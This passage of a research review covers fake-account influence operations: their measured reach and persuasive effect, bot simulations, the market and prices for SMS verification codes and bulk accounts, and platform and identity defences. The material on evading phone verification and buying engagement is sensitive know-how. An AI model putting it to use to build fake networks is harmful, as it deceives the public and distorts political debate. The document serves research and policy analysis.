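In October 2022, shortly before the American midterm elections, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six fake networks with technical links to China or Iran. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, had no likes.

That percentage may make the networks look less successful than they were. The tweets appear to include retweets, and when someone likes a retweet, Twitter credits the original post. People also read many posts without liking them. Still, the networks differed greatly in the response they got:

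| Network | Accounts | Tweets | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked, mostly about world affairs | 1,872 | 310,043 | Total not given |
| China-linked, mostly posing as Trump supporters | 22 | 255,604 | 486,189 likes |
| Iran-linked, promoting a news website | 37 | 109,410 | Total not given |
| Iran-linked, mostly posing as opponents of Trump | 16 | 24,579 | 1,359,772 likes |
| Iran-linked, including an invented campaign group | 5 | 5,832 | At most 612 reactions to any of the group's tweets |
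| China-linked, posing as Florida voters | 3 | 396 | At most 78 likes for any tweet |

The network with 16 accounts averaged 55 likes per tweet. Even if all 16 had liked every tweet from the network, they would have supplied only about 393,000 likes, so at least 966,000 came from other accounts. Some of those accounts may also have been fake, but the network clearly reached an audience. One of its accounts, under the name Alicia Smith, had 24,319 followers, and its most popular tweet, about the Ukrainian president turning down asylum, got 29,120 likes. The account had joined a community of Trump's opponents who deliberately followed one another, so many of its readers probably agreed with it already.

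The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to its reach. In August 2026, X reported a suspected Chinese farm of 200,000 accounts. DiResta points out that only about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, the subject that drew attention to the case. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience.

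The Internet Research Agency (IRA) reached people. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of its tweets in the eight months before the 2016 election. They collected about 1.2 billion tweets from all the accounts that 1,496 survey participants followed, and looked for posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

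About 63% of the participants had at least one IRA post in their timelines, but 1% of participants, about 15 people, received 70% of all such posts, and 10% received 98%. Those 15 people must have averaged roughly 30,000 IRA posts each. In a typical week of the last month before the election, more than half of the participants received none. Participants averaged about four IRA posts a day that month, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

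These are counts of posts a person could have seen, and Eady and colleagues did not know which ones anyone read. Most of the posts appeared because an ordinary account the participant followed had retweeted them, so the IRA depended on real users to reach most of its audience.

### How far a network could carry a message

Counting reposts doesn't show how much fake accounts contributed to a message's spread, because some people would have shared it anyway. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (September 2026), Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues tried to estimate that contribution from the accounts' positions in a cascade, the branching chain of reposts that starts from one post.

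For each cascade (a message and all its reposts), the researchers counted how many other users had reposted directly from a coordinated account, then divided that by the highest total the same number of accounts could have achieved. Suppose A, B and C repost a message from its author, four more people repost it from A, and one reposts it from B. If B and C are the coordinated accounts, they reached one person. The two best-placed accounts, the author's and A's, together reached six others (B, C and A's four). The coordinated accounts therefore achieved 1/6, or 17%, of the maximum.

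The researchers applied this to 4,116 cascades from the 2019 British election. They had to reconstruct the cascades partly by guesswork because Twitter's data did not show who had reposted from whom. In larger cascades, coordinated accounts often achieved only about 10% of the maximum. This is weak evidence about fake accounts, because "coordinated" meant only that the accounts behaved alike. Nizzoli and colleagues had found that such groups in the same election data included people campaigning openly about their taxes and pensions.

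For known state-backed operations, Di Marco and colleagues used a simulation instead. They built a network of who had reposted whom and started an imaginary message at all of an operation's accounts. Each account that received the message had a single 30% chance of passing it to each of its neighbours. For comparison, they also started the message at an equal number of well-connected accounts, and then at an equal number of random ones.

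Most of the Iranian operations and one from Ecuador spread the message further than the well-connected accounts did. The Russian, Chinese and Thai operations generally did worse, though many operations came close. Most operations also scored well when the researchers extracted cascades from these networks and used the first method, so the low British figures are probably due to the accounts or the data rather than the method.

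The simulation measures potential reach. It treats every message as equally interesting and every user as equally willing to share, and it ignores the platform's ranking. The data are also far more complete for the operations' accounts than for ordinary users, which may distort who looks well connected. Neither method compares a real cascade with what would have happened without the fake accounts, so neither can show how much farther those accounts made a message spread.

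### Which tactics spread the most junk

It would be unethical to release fake accounts on a real platform to compare their tactics, so researchers have also used simulations. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) created an artificial network in which each account has a short feed of recent posts from the accounts it follows. When the program picks an account, that account either posts something new or reshares an item from its feed.

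Each item has a quality and an appeal, and people choose what to reshare by appeal alone. Items created by people have equal quality and appeal. Bots' items have no quality but are at least as appealing as people's. If a feed contains two human items with appeals of 0.2 and 0.3 and a bot's item with an appeal of 0.5, the bot's item has a 50% chance of being the one reshared.

Infiltration, or getting many people to follow the bots, did the most damage. The average quality of what people shared fell sharply once each person followed about 1% of the bots. With 1,000 bots, that would mean everyone followed about ten of them. Making low-quality posts more appealing also reduced average quality, but it made little difference once people followed more than about 1% of the bots.

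In the model, targeting popular users did slightly more harm than random targeting when bots had few followers, but less harm once people followed more than 1% of the bots. Popular users' feeds filled up with junk, so adding more had little effect, while less of it reached people with fewer followers. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, later ran a version of the model on a real network of accounts and again found infiltration the most harmful tactic.

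The bots' followers are an input to the model, but real operators have to win them, and most of the midterm networks had trouble doing that. The simulated people never recognise or unfollow a bot, and the platform never removes one. Lou and colleagues found a similar pattern on Twitter, where human tweets linking to unreliable articles increased faster than bot tweets did. But they used Botometer to separate the bots from the humans, so its errors affect this result too, and an article that attracts bots may also attract people for the same reasons.

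### How fake approval affects real people

The best evidence that false popularity influences people comes from experiments with votes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied a news-sharing site where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, they added a single up-vote or down-vote to randomly chosen new comments and left the others alone. According to a press report reprinted by Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 comments received an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the choice had to be random because a comment with many votes may simply be good, and would then attract more votes anyway.

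MIT News reports that the next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it. If five in a hundred readers would normally have up-voted a comment, between six and seven would do so after a fake up-vote. This small difference accumulated, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect overall, because although they attracted some further down-votes, other users voted the comments back up.

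The herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, general news or entertainment. Taylor and his colleagues checked whether the fake votes had merely drawn in more people who tended to vote positively. They found little sign of this and concluded that the fake votes had changed how at least some users judged the comments.

That site sorted comments only by time, so a vote could not move one up the page. Reddit sorts by score. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment there and got different results:

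| Fake vote | Effect on final score of posts | Effect on final score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 11% higher | No clear increase |
| Down | 5% lower | 37% lower |

The experiment covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. An early up-vote also made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. On Reddit, unlike on the first site, users did not cancel out the down-votes. A plausible reason is that Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so few people would have seen a comment that ranked below those. However, a few very popular items dominated the averages, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether up-votes had helped comments.

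These experiments assigned the fake votes at random, so they are stronger evidence of cause and effect than any study of a real network. They used only one fake vote per item, whereas an operator can supply hundreds. But they measured how people rated a post or comment, and someone can up-vote a comment about taxes because others seem to like it without changing their opinion about taxes.

Fake accounts might also affect what people are willing to say. The "spiral of silence" is a theory that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their side look smaller and silences others. Suppose a resident who opposes closing the street will speak only if at least half of the comments she reads agree with her. She speaks if six comments are against the closure and four are in favour. If three fake accounts add comments in favour, only 6 of 13 comments, or 46%, agree with her,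 and she says nothing. If one of the six opponents then deletes their comment for the same reason, the next opponent sees 5 of 12, or 42%.

In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated a network of people who each held one of two opposing opinions. People grew more confident when neighbours expressed the same opinion and less confident when they expressed the other. The bots always expressed their opinion. In a highly polarised population, bots making up 2 to 4% of the network could be enough for their side to dominate in two out of three cases, depending on their position in the network and how densely it was connected.

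A very small group could silence a view this way, even if at least as many people privately hold it as hold the opposing view. But if the two sides start out equal, either would win about half the time without bots, so the bots raise one side's chance from about half to two in three, which is far from a guarantee. The result also depends on people judging public opinion by the accounts around them. Someone who also talks to family and colleagues and sees opinion polls might be harder to silence. Nobody in the simulation could recognise a bot, and the study did not measure how often the effect happens on a real platform.

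### Russian accounts and American voters

Two research teams looked for changes in people's views after contact with IRA accounts. Eady and colleagues surveyed their 1,496 participants in April 2016 and again just before the November election, and asked afterwards how they had voted. The surveys covered general ideology and eight issues, such as a border wall with Mexico and tariffs on China. Participants also said where they thought Trump and Hillary Clinton stood, which the researchers used to measure how polarised the candidates seemed.

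The researchers compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones to avoid mistaking long-standing differences between people for effects of the tweets. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, perceived polarisation or voting. Self-described strong Republicans had received about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents, so many of the most exposed people already favoured Trump.

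Finding no effect doesn't prove there was none, so the team also calculated how large an effect the data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could rule out any effect above 0.2 standard deviations. If people's answers on a 100-point scale typically changed by 25 points between surveys, an effect of that size would be a shift of five points. This excludes a large effect, but Eady and colleagues cite field experiments in which targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by only about 0.01 standard deviations. Their study could not have detected an effect that small.

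The estimate for voting was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is almost the same as Trump's 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin, his narrowest according to the researchers. However, Clinton would have needed to win several states, and only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If non-users were unaffected and voted at the same rate, a rise of 0.78 points among users would be about 0.16 points across the electorate. The data therefore don't support the claim that IRA tweets decided the election, though they can't exclude a small effect. They are also observational, so the people who received many IRA posts may have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed.

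Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, examined direct contact between Twitter users and IRA accounts. They already had two surveys, from October and November 2017, of 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter identified 4,256 IRA accounts for them, so they could see which respondents had followed, liked or otherwise interacted with one, or had a friend who mentioned one.

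They compared people before and after contact on six measures:

- how warmly they felt about the other party
- whether they would mind having its supporters as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten political questions
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts supported their own party

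None of the six measures changed significantly. About 19% of participants had interacted with an IRA account, but on average these interactions made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets. Those who interacted with one were mostly very interested in politics and followed accounts that agreed with them, so they may have been hard to persuade of anything new.

The main comparison included only 44 people who had contact with the IRA and 1,106 who did not, because Bail and colleagues left out anyone who had already interacted with it so that they could observe people before their first contact. With groups that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers' model adjusted for other differences between people, which may have made smaller effects somewhat easier to detect.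 They also looked at self-described ideology from February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people in the contact group, and again found no significant change.

By late 2017 Twitter had removed many IRA accounts, and the number active each day had fallen from about 300 to 100. Bail and colleagues could not test whether the IRA had affected the 2016 election, and they had no data on independents or votes. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (2022), however, cites a working paper that found changes in how often people tweeted, and in the tone of their tweets, after IRA accounts had contacted them. The working paper describes this as a correlation. An argument that angered someone could have both attracted a troll and changed their tweets.

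### Is the threat exaggerated?

Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated have the better evidence on votes. The two surveys are consistent with research on ordinary campaigns. Bail and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact on general-election votes to be zero. American campaigns know their voters and speak their language, so it would be surprising if foreign operators did much better with a few tweets a day.

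Public alarm about a network of fake accounts can also help its operator. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust the election result. In a more recent example from DiResta, politicians responded to X's announcement by describing about 200 accounts that had posted on AI and energy policy as 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres. The inflated number made it easier to dismiss many Americans' own concerns about electricity prices and water use. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither Eady's team nor DiResta measured how much trust or political influence anyone lost because of the alarm.

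Others object that surveys of voters measure the wrong kind of harm. A network that harasses a journalist can succeed without changing any reader's mind, if the journalist stops writing. *Coordinated inauthentic behavior* (Murero, 2023) includes mass harassment among the uses of such networks in arguments about Covid vaccines. The network that Sophie Zhang reported in Azerbaijan harassed the opposition, and the bots that flooded Russian protest hashtags in 2011 needed only to disrupt the discussion there. These cases show that operators use the tactic, but not how many people it silences. Researchers could find out by asking the targets, who are too few to appear in a national sample.

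There is stronger evidence that fake activity can affect rankings. The Reddit experiment showed that one early vote can change how well a post does, and the fake Turkish trends got onto a list that Twitter showed to everyone. Eady and colleagues counted only IRA posts that reached participants' timelines, so they would have missed an ordinary person's post that fake likes had pushed up the rankings. They also covered only Twitter, though the IRA was active on Facebook and Instagram too.

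A fake account with a small audience may still matter in a local election. The invented campaign group in the midterm data, 10Votes, had 2,244 followers on Twitter. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, several progressive politicians thanked it for its support, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets. A Reddit account with a matching name had a score of more than 150,000 and appeared to moderate a political forum. The politicians' replies were mostly routine, and nobody has shown that the endorsement won a vote. But a few hundred votes can decide a county election, and a national survey of 1,496 people would probably include nobody who voted in it.

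The hardest objection to test is that fake accounts may change people's views slowly. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* lists declining trust in institutions among the possible effects of large groups of AI-run accounts, and such a decline might take years. Eady's team followed people for about seven months, and Bail's team measured most of its outcomes only a month apart. To detect a gradual effect, researchers would have to follow people for much longer and separate the influence of fake accounts from everything else that affects trust over the same period.

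## The market in fake accounts and the checks at sign-up, 2019 to 2026

An operator can buy ready-made accounts. Some businesses supply phone numbers, and others use those numbers to register accounts, store the accounts until they look established, or use them to sell likes, followers and comments. One company may do several of these jobs, and small dealers resell one another's stock.

### From phone number to finished account

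Most platforms text a code to new users to check that they have a real phone. An SMS verification service receives the code on a number it controls and passes it to the buyer, who never needs the phone or its SIM card. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes vendors with "farms" of thousands of SIM cards.

Some vendors use virtual numbers instead, which telecoms companies sell to businesses in bulk. These are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies the supplier, and many platforms now block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier is much harder to distinguish from a normal customer's.

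A vendor can sell the same phone number many times, for instance once each for Facebook, a dating app and a taxi service. Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, says vendors recover the cost of the SIM card from popular apps and make their profit from the many less popular ones.

Other numbers are disposable, and websites called public SMS gateways display the messages sent to them. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that people used these numbers mostly to get around verification. Messages related to creating fake accounts had risen from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Some gateway operators also seemed to have strong ties to sellers of phone-verified accounts.

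People also make accounts by hand for very little money. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client on a website for small paid jobs who paid about $252 for 2,290 YouTube accounts, or 11 cents each. Many different people had created the accounts, so methods that look for accounts with a single creator could not be expected to catch them.

### What a phone code costs

Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, introduced an index of the daily price of these codes in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. They identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and calculated prices from four at a time.

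COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the index's average price gives more weight to vendors with more codes in stock. If one vendor offers 900 codes at 10 cents and another offers 100 at $1, the weighted average is 19 cents, while a simple average would be 55 cents. The calculation uses the vendors' own prices and stock figures, so it doesn't show how many codes they sold.

These were the average prices from July 2024 to July 2025:

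| Country of the number | Price of a code | Platform | Price of a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

Buying a code doesn't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another, mainly because of the difference between virtual and physical SIM cards. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts too, a 10-cent code would cost about 48 cents per success from the first provider and 11 cents from the second. The platform may also suspend the account later. WhatsApp told Reuters that it uses technical and behavioural signals as well as phone numbers (*Key barrier to online fraud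 can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*).

Not every buyer runs a fake network. One vendor, which objected to the researchers calling it a "gray market" business, told Reuters that its customers included software testers and people protecting their personal data.

The Cambridge team also compared prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a code rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The researchers attribute the difference to the visible phone numbers on Telegram and WhatsApp accounts, which mean that an operator posing as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, most readers would not notice that an account posting about an American election was registered with a Russian number.

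This pattern fits the theory that influence operations increase demand before elections. But the index doesn't record who bought the codes. Fraudsters might also want local accounts at election time, and prices can rise because vendors have fewer phone numbers to sell.

### When several accounts share a number

A finished account can cost less than a single verification code. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) compared average prices in three markets and found Instagram accounts for 0.8 euro cents, X accounts for 1.3 and Facebook accounts for 8.6. One possible explanation is that some sellers registered accounts with only an email address. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines another, that several accounts can share one phone number.

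In their model, the cost of *g* accounts is

*K* × ⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *g* × *c*

where *K* is the price of a number, *m* is how many accounts it can verify, *c* is every other cost per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a number costs 50 cents and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another 5 cents to make. A hundred accounts need 20 numbers and cost $15 in total. Someone who assumed one number per account would estimate $55, or 3.7 times as much. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculate that such estimates are between 1.6 and 4.3 times too high.

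In the same model, making phone numbers more expensive can be a poor defence, because doubling the price to $1 costs an honest person with one account 50 cents more but the operator only 10 cents more per account. Limiting each number to one account would instead raise the operator's bill from $15 to $55 without changing the honest person's cost. But the limit would disadvantage families who share a phone, and it would not stop vendors from selling the same number once for each of several hundred platforms.

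### Buying fake likes to test platforms

Since 2019, NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, has tested platforms by buying fake engagement and checking how much the platforms remove. In the first round, it spent €300 on engagement for 105 posts and identified 18,739 accounts that had delivered the likes, comments, views and follows. Four weeks later, four-fifths of the engagement was still online.

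With these tests, researchers can estimate recall, which neither Tuenti nor Facebook could do when evaluating their detectors. The accounts that deliver bought likes are a sample of known amplifiers, some of which may be hijacked, and the researchers can count how many the platform removes. The tests don't measure precision, so a platform could do well while also removing many real users.

In the 2025 round, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues created 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and published 126 non-political posts. They bought engagement from ten providers and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it. They checked the accounts after five weeks and the engagement after four:

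| Platform | Accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement still online, 2024 | Engagement still online, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | Not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | Nearly 100% | 68% or 83% |

The researchers report that the seven platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, compared with about 13% in 2024. The 50.4% figure is the simple average of the platforms' removal rates, not the share of all 30,011 accounts that were removed. VKontakte, a Russian social network, raised the average considerably, but the other six platforms still averaged 43%, a large improvement.

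The report contains some inconsistencies. It gives TikTok's remaining engagement as 83.13% in the text but 68.13% in a table. The higher figure better fits the text's description of TikTok and Instagram as weaker performers, but the report doesn't show which figure is correct. The summary says X removed "approximately half" of the fake accounts and interactions, but the detailed results give 82% for accounts.

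The cost of the ordinary likes, comments, shares and views is also unclear. The main text gives it as €252, but the summary gives that figure as the cost of a separate advertising test. The summary is probably right, because the test's listed costs of €130 and €121 add up to €251.

Removing a fake account doesn't always remove its engagement. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky left all of it. If a ranking system still counts that engagement, the customer continues to benefit after the accounts are gone.

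The team also reported a sample of the surviving accounts to each platform, but this rarely got them removed. Five days later, Facebook had removed nearly a quarter of those reported to it, the highest share of any platform, while X had removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. The last two figures reflect less badly on X and VKontakte than they seem to, because both had already removed most of the fakes, and the remaining ones may have been harder to recognise.

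Fake engagement also arrived more slowly. Providers delivered about 76.5% of it within three days, compared with 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat slow delivery as a sign of better defences, though providers may also slow down deliberately to avoid attention.

Platforms also accepted payment from fake accounts to show posts to real people, which could give an operator an audience without any amplifier accounts. The team bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and set up advertising on an ordinary fake account on X. For €130, the advertisements got 206,234 views and 200 likes. When the team then ordered fake comments on the advertisements, Instagram posts received more than three times as many as the team had ordered within three days, while TikTok posts received none.

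### What bought engagement reveals about political networks

The NATO results don't show how well platforms catch political networks. The researchers chose harmless subjects and bought from public sellers, who use the same accounts for one customer after another. That reuse gives detectors such as SynchroTrap many shared actions to compare. A small team writing as local voters may use its accounts for only one campaign, so a platform could remove 82% of bought amplifiers and still miss most of that team's accounts. Platforms might also catch political networks more often than bought accounts, because they employ investigators to look for political campaigns but may leave cheap likes to automatic systems.

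Most of the other material the bought accounts promoted was commercial, including cryptocurrency scams, but some of it was political. The team found political or military content on every platform except Instagram. On Facebook, hundreds of the accounts followed pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources and showed missile launches and naval exercises. This doesn't show that the Chinese government was a customer, because anyone can order followers for a page, and amplifier accounts may follow popular pages to look normal.

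Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace ten of the team's cryptocurrency payments to providers but could reliably follow only four, because the other six passed through services that mix many customers' money. One provider, probably in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments to a single address since September 2023, and may have received more through other addresses. Activity at that address fell sharply after the many elections of 2024, but the records don't show what the provider's customers were promoting.

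### Accounts with nothing to compare

Aged accounts are valuable because a platform or reader may distrust a new one. Behavioural detection has little to analyse while these accounts sit unused. SynchroTrap's similarity score for two accounts that have done nothing is undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0. Inactivity is not suspicious either, since many real people open an account and never post.

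The 575,000 dormant accounts from Pakistan that Meta found partly through their names were probably stock of this kind. Software had registered them in bursts. In Meta's example, a real Hindi name, Ujjwal Kashyap, contains joined consonants, while a fake one repeats one letter three times and then another letter, a little like "SSSSS KKKKK". Meta also found that these registrations differed from those of ordinary users, but didn't say how.

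These clues can expose accounts before anyone uses them, but the names exposed the network only because the program didn't account for how Hindi works. Meta thinks one group probably made the accounts for another to use, though it can't rule out a single operator. It removed them as accounts stockpiled for scams and reported no political use. A buyer could have used them for scams or politics, so investigators who wait to see what such accounts post may be too late.

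X has described a much larger stock of accounts but given much less evidence. In early 2026 Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said that China had "a pool of 5-10 million accounts" from before he tightened registration. According to the news site Domino Theory, he accused the Chinese government of using them to fill search results with pornography during political unrest. In 2020 Twitter disclosed a Chinese network of about 174,000 accounts, the largest such disclosure that Domino Theory mentions. Bier's pool would be roughly 30 to 60 times as big.

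Bier made the claim in a reply to users. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* points out that X released no data and didn't explain how it got the number. Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* has since reported his departure.

There is independent evidence that old accounts have posted this kind of spam. When protests against Covid restrictions spread through China in November 2022, people who searched Twitter for Chinese cities found many escort ads. Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China* quotes a Stanford researcher who noticed that many of the ads came from accounts that had been dormant for years.

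The evidence that the government was behind the spam is weaker. Domino Theory notes that the *New York Times* and the Stanford Internet Observatory thought the timing was probably a coincidence, because the surge had begun slightly before the protests. State campaigns also usually spread the Communist Party's own messages. X may have login data that supports Bier's claim, but outsiders can't check it.

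If Bier is right about the dates, the case also shows a limit of stricter sign-up checks. They don't affect existing accounts, and may make those accounts more valuable because replacements are harder to create.

### X's location labels

In November 2025, X added a page to each profile that shows the country or region where the account appears to be based, which X infers from internet addresses. The page also shows how often the username has changed. It may warn that the location could be wrong because of a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from elsewhere.

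*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and mentioned politics in their biographies. The label contradicted the claimed location for half of them. The study followed all the accounts for seven weeks before the change and 14 weeks after it.

The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change. Suppose the mismatched accounts went from 100 posts a week to 80, while the matched accounts went from 100 to 92. Without the labels, the mismatched accounts would presumably also have fallen to 92, so the estimated effect is the drop from 92 to 80, or 13%. The study's actual estimate was 13.1%. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the labels, and their trends had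 been similar before the labels appeared.

The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia, with no clear change in Europe. Chuai and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels discouraged deliberate deception, since an American is more likely to have moved to Europe than to Africa or Asia. The inference is reasonable, but accounts in different regions may have differed in other ways, such as how much they relied on American customers.

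The average number of reposts and replies per post did not change significantly, possibly because the label is on the profile page and not beside each post. The mismatched accounts had posted more about cryptocurrency and more scams than the matched ones, but had no distinctive political leaning. Many may therefore have belonged to fraudsters rather than the foreign governments that many people had in mind. The mismatched accounts continued most of their posting despite the labels.

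The labels have been more useful as extra evidence about accounts already under suspicion. Huo (2025) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University checked accounts that posed as British people discussing Scottish independence. He and his colleagues had long suspected that Iran's government controlled them, and one now carried the label "Connected via Iran Android App". The label is evidence that the account was run from Iran, but not that the government controlled it.

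A correct location label can also be suspicious. China blocks X, so ordinary users there connect through VPNs and appear to be somewhere else. Domino Theory found at least 12 accounts that X labelled as being in China and that posted about islands claimed by both China and Japan. These accounts may have had official permission to connect directly. In 2019, Twitter had noticed that some state-linked accounts used unblocked IP addresses in mainland China.

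But a mismatch doesn't prove deception, because X's location data can be wrong. Fortune (2025) found that X placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan. Bier claimed 99.99% accuracy, but according to Social Media Today he had also acknowledged that X showed the wrong current location for some accounts and the wrong country of creation for some older ones.

Human Rights Watch objects in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that users can replace their country with a wider region but can't hide their location completely. A journalist who has fled abroad may not want a hostile government to know even the region. The Cambridge researchers support country labels but acknowledge that many vendors sell ways around them. Professional operators can therefore buy a false location, but the labels may still expose exiles who don't know how to do so.

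### Phone and identity rules

Governments can also make phone numbers harder to get. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to photo identification rules and expensive SIM cards. Verifying 10,000 accounts would cost about $49,300 at Japan's average price and $1,000 at Britain's. That difference could ruin a seller of one-cent accounts but would matter much less to an organisation like the Internet Research Agency, whose wider programme had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million.

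Strict rules in one country don't protect its people from accounts registered with phone numbers from another. An operator targeting Japanese users on X can buy British numbers, because other users don't see an account's number. The rules should be more effective on WhatsApp and Telegram, where a foreign number would look out of place.

In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of codes for Russian numbers. But vendors based in Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries.

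Platforms could ask for identity documents. VKontakte requires advertisers to pass an official identity check, so the NATO team left it out of the advertising test. But a company that stores documents can lose them in a data breach or have to hand them to a government, and some people have no suitable document. Dealers may also sell accounts that have already passed a check. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites, warns that accepting email addresses or text messages as proof could support a cheap trade in reusable verified accounts.

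### One person, one credential

Proof of personhood is meant to show that each account belongs to a different human being without revealing who that person is. One early idea was the "pseudonym party", where people gather in person at the same time so that nobody can collect two credentials. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed digital credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person only one, and websites can't use it to identify the person or follow them from site to site.

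A typical system would work as follows:

1. The issuer checks that Ana is a real person who has not already received a credential.
2. Ana's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer approves a scrambled version of it without seeing the number itself.
3. When Ana joins a forum, her phone sends a "zero-knowledge proof", a calculation that shows she has an approved secret without revealing which one.
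4. The phone also combines her secret with the forum's name to produce a code. The same secret always produces the same code for that forum, so the forum can refuse her a second account.
5. On a video site, her secret produces an unrelated code, so the two sites can't match her accounts by comparing codes.

World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, uses a device called the Orb to photograph people's eyes. The iris pattern is turned into a code, which the system uses to detect when someone tries to register twice.

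In the invented street debate, three operators ran 300 accounts. At 10 cents per phone code, verifying them all would cost $30. If the site allowed one account per credential, the operators could use their own three but would have to rent another 297 from other people, which would cost $5,940 at an invented price of $20 each. The issuer acts as the central authority that Douceur thought necessary in 2002. If the site accepted credentials from several issuers, though, each operator could get one from every issuer and open several accounts.

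A credential doesn't prove that its owner wrote a post, because the owner can lend it to an operator or let software run the account. The sale of 2,290 YouTube accounts for 11 cents each shows that people will register accounts for a stranger for very little. They might want more for a credential, because handing it over could stop them from opening their own account on the same site. But $20 is a lot of money in some countries, where an operator could look for sellers.

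The privacy of these systems depends on details that most users can't check. A badly designed system might let an issuer and a website work together to identify someone. A leaked iris code is a more lasting problem than a leaked password, because people can't change their eyes. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World ID's developer to stop collecting biometric data in the country.

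A compulsory credential would also exclude real people, such as those without documents, a smartphone or a way to reach an issuer. Some people have good reasons for a second account, such as discussing an illness without their colleagues finding out. Allowing each person three accounts would help them, but would also give every operator three accounts per credential.

The risk is greatest for people who need protection from their own government. A dissident could post without revealing her name to the website, but she would first have to identify herself to an issuer, which might refuse her. If the only issuer were the government she criticised, it could keep her off every site that required a credential.

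## Who can check the platforms, 2018 to 2026

A platform decides which networks to look for, which accounts to remove and how much to tell the public. Suppose it removes 10,000 accounts one year and 50,000 the next. Operators may have made more fakes, the platform may have searched harder, or it may have lowered its standard of proof and removed more real people. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the accounts, or at least a fair sample of them.

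Shared data also lets researchers correct one another. One team used Twitter's public archive to argue that governments' fake accounts had worked together, and a second team used the same archive to show that the evidence was weak.

### Shared data, 2018 to 2022

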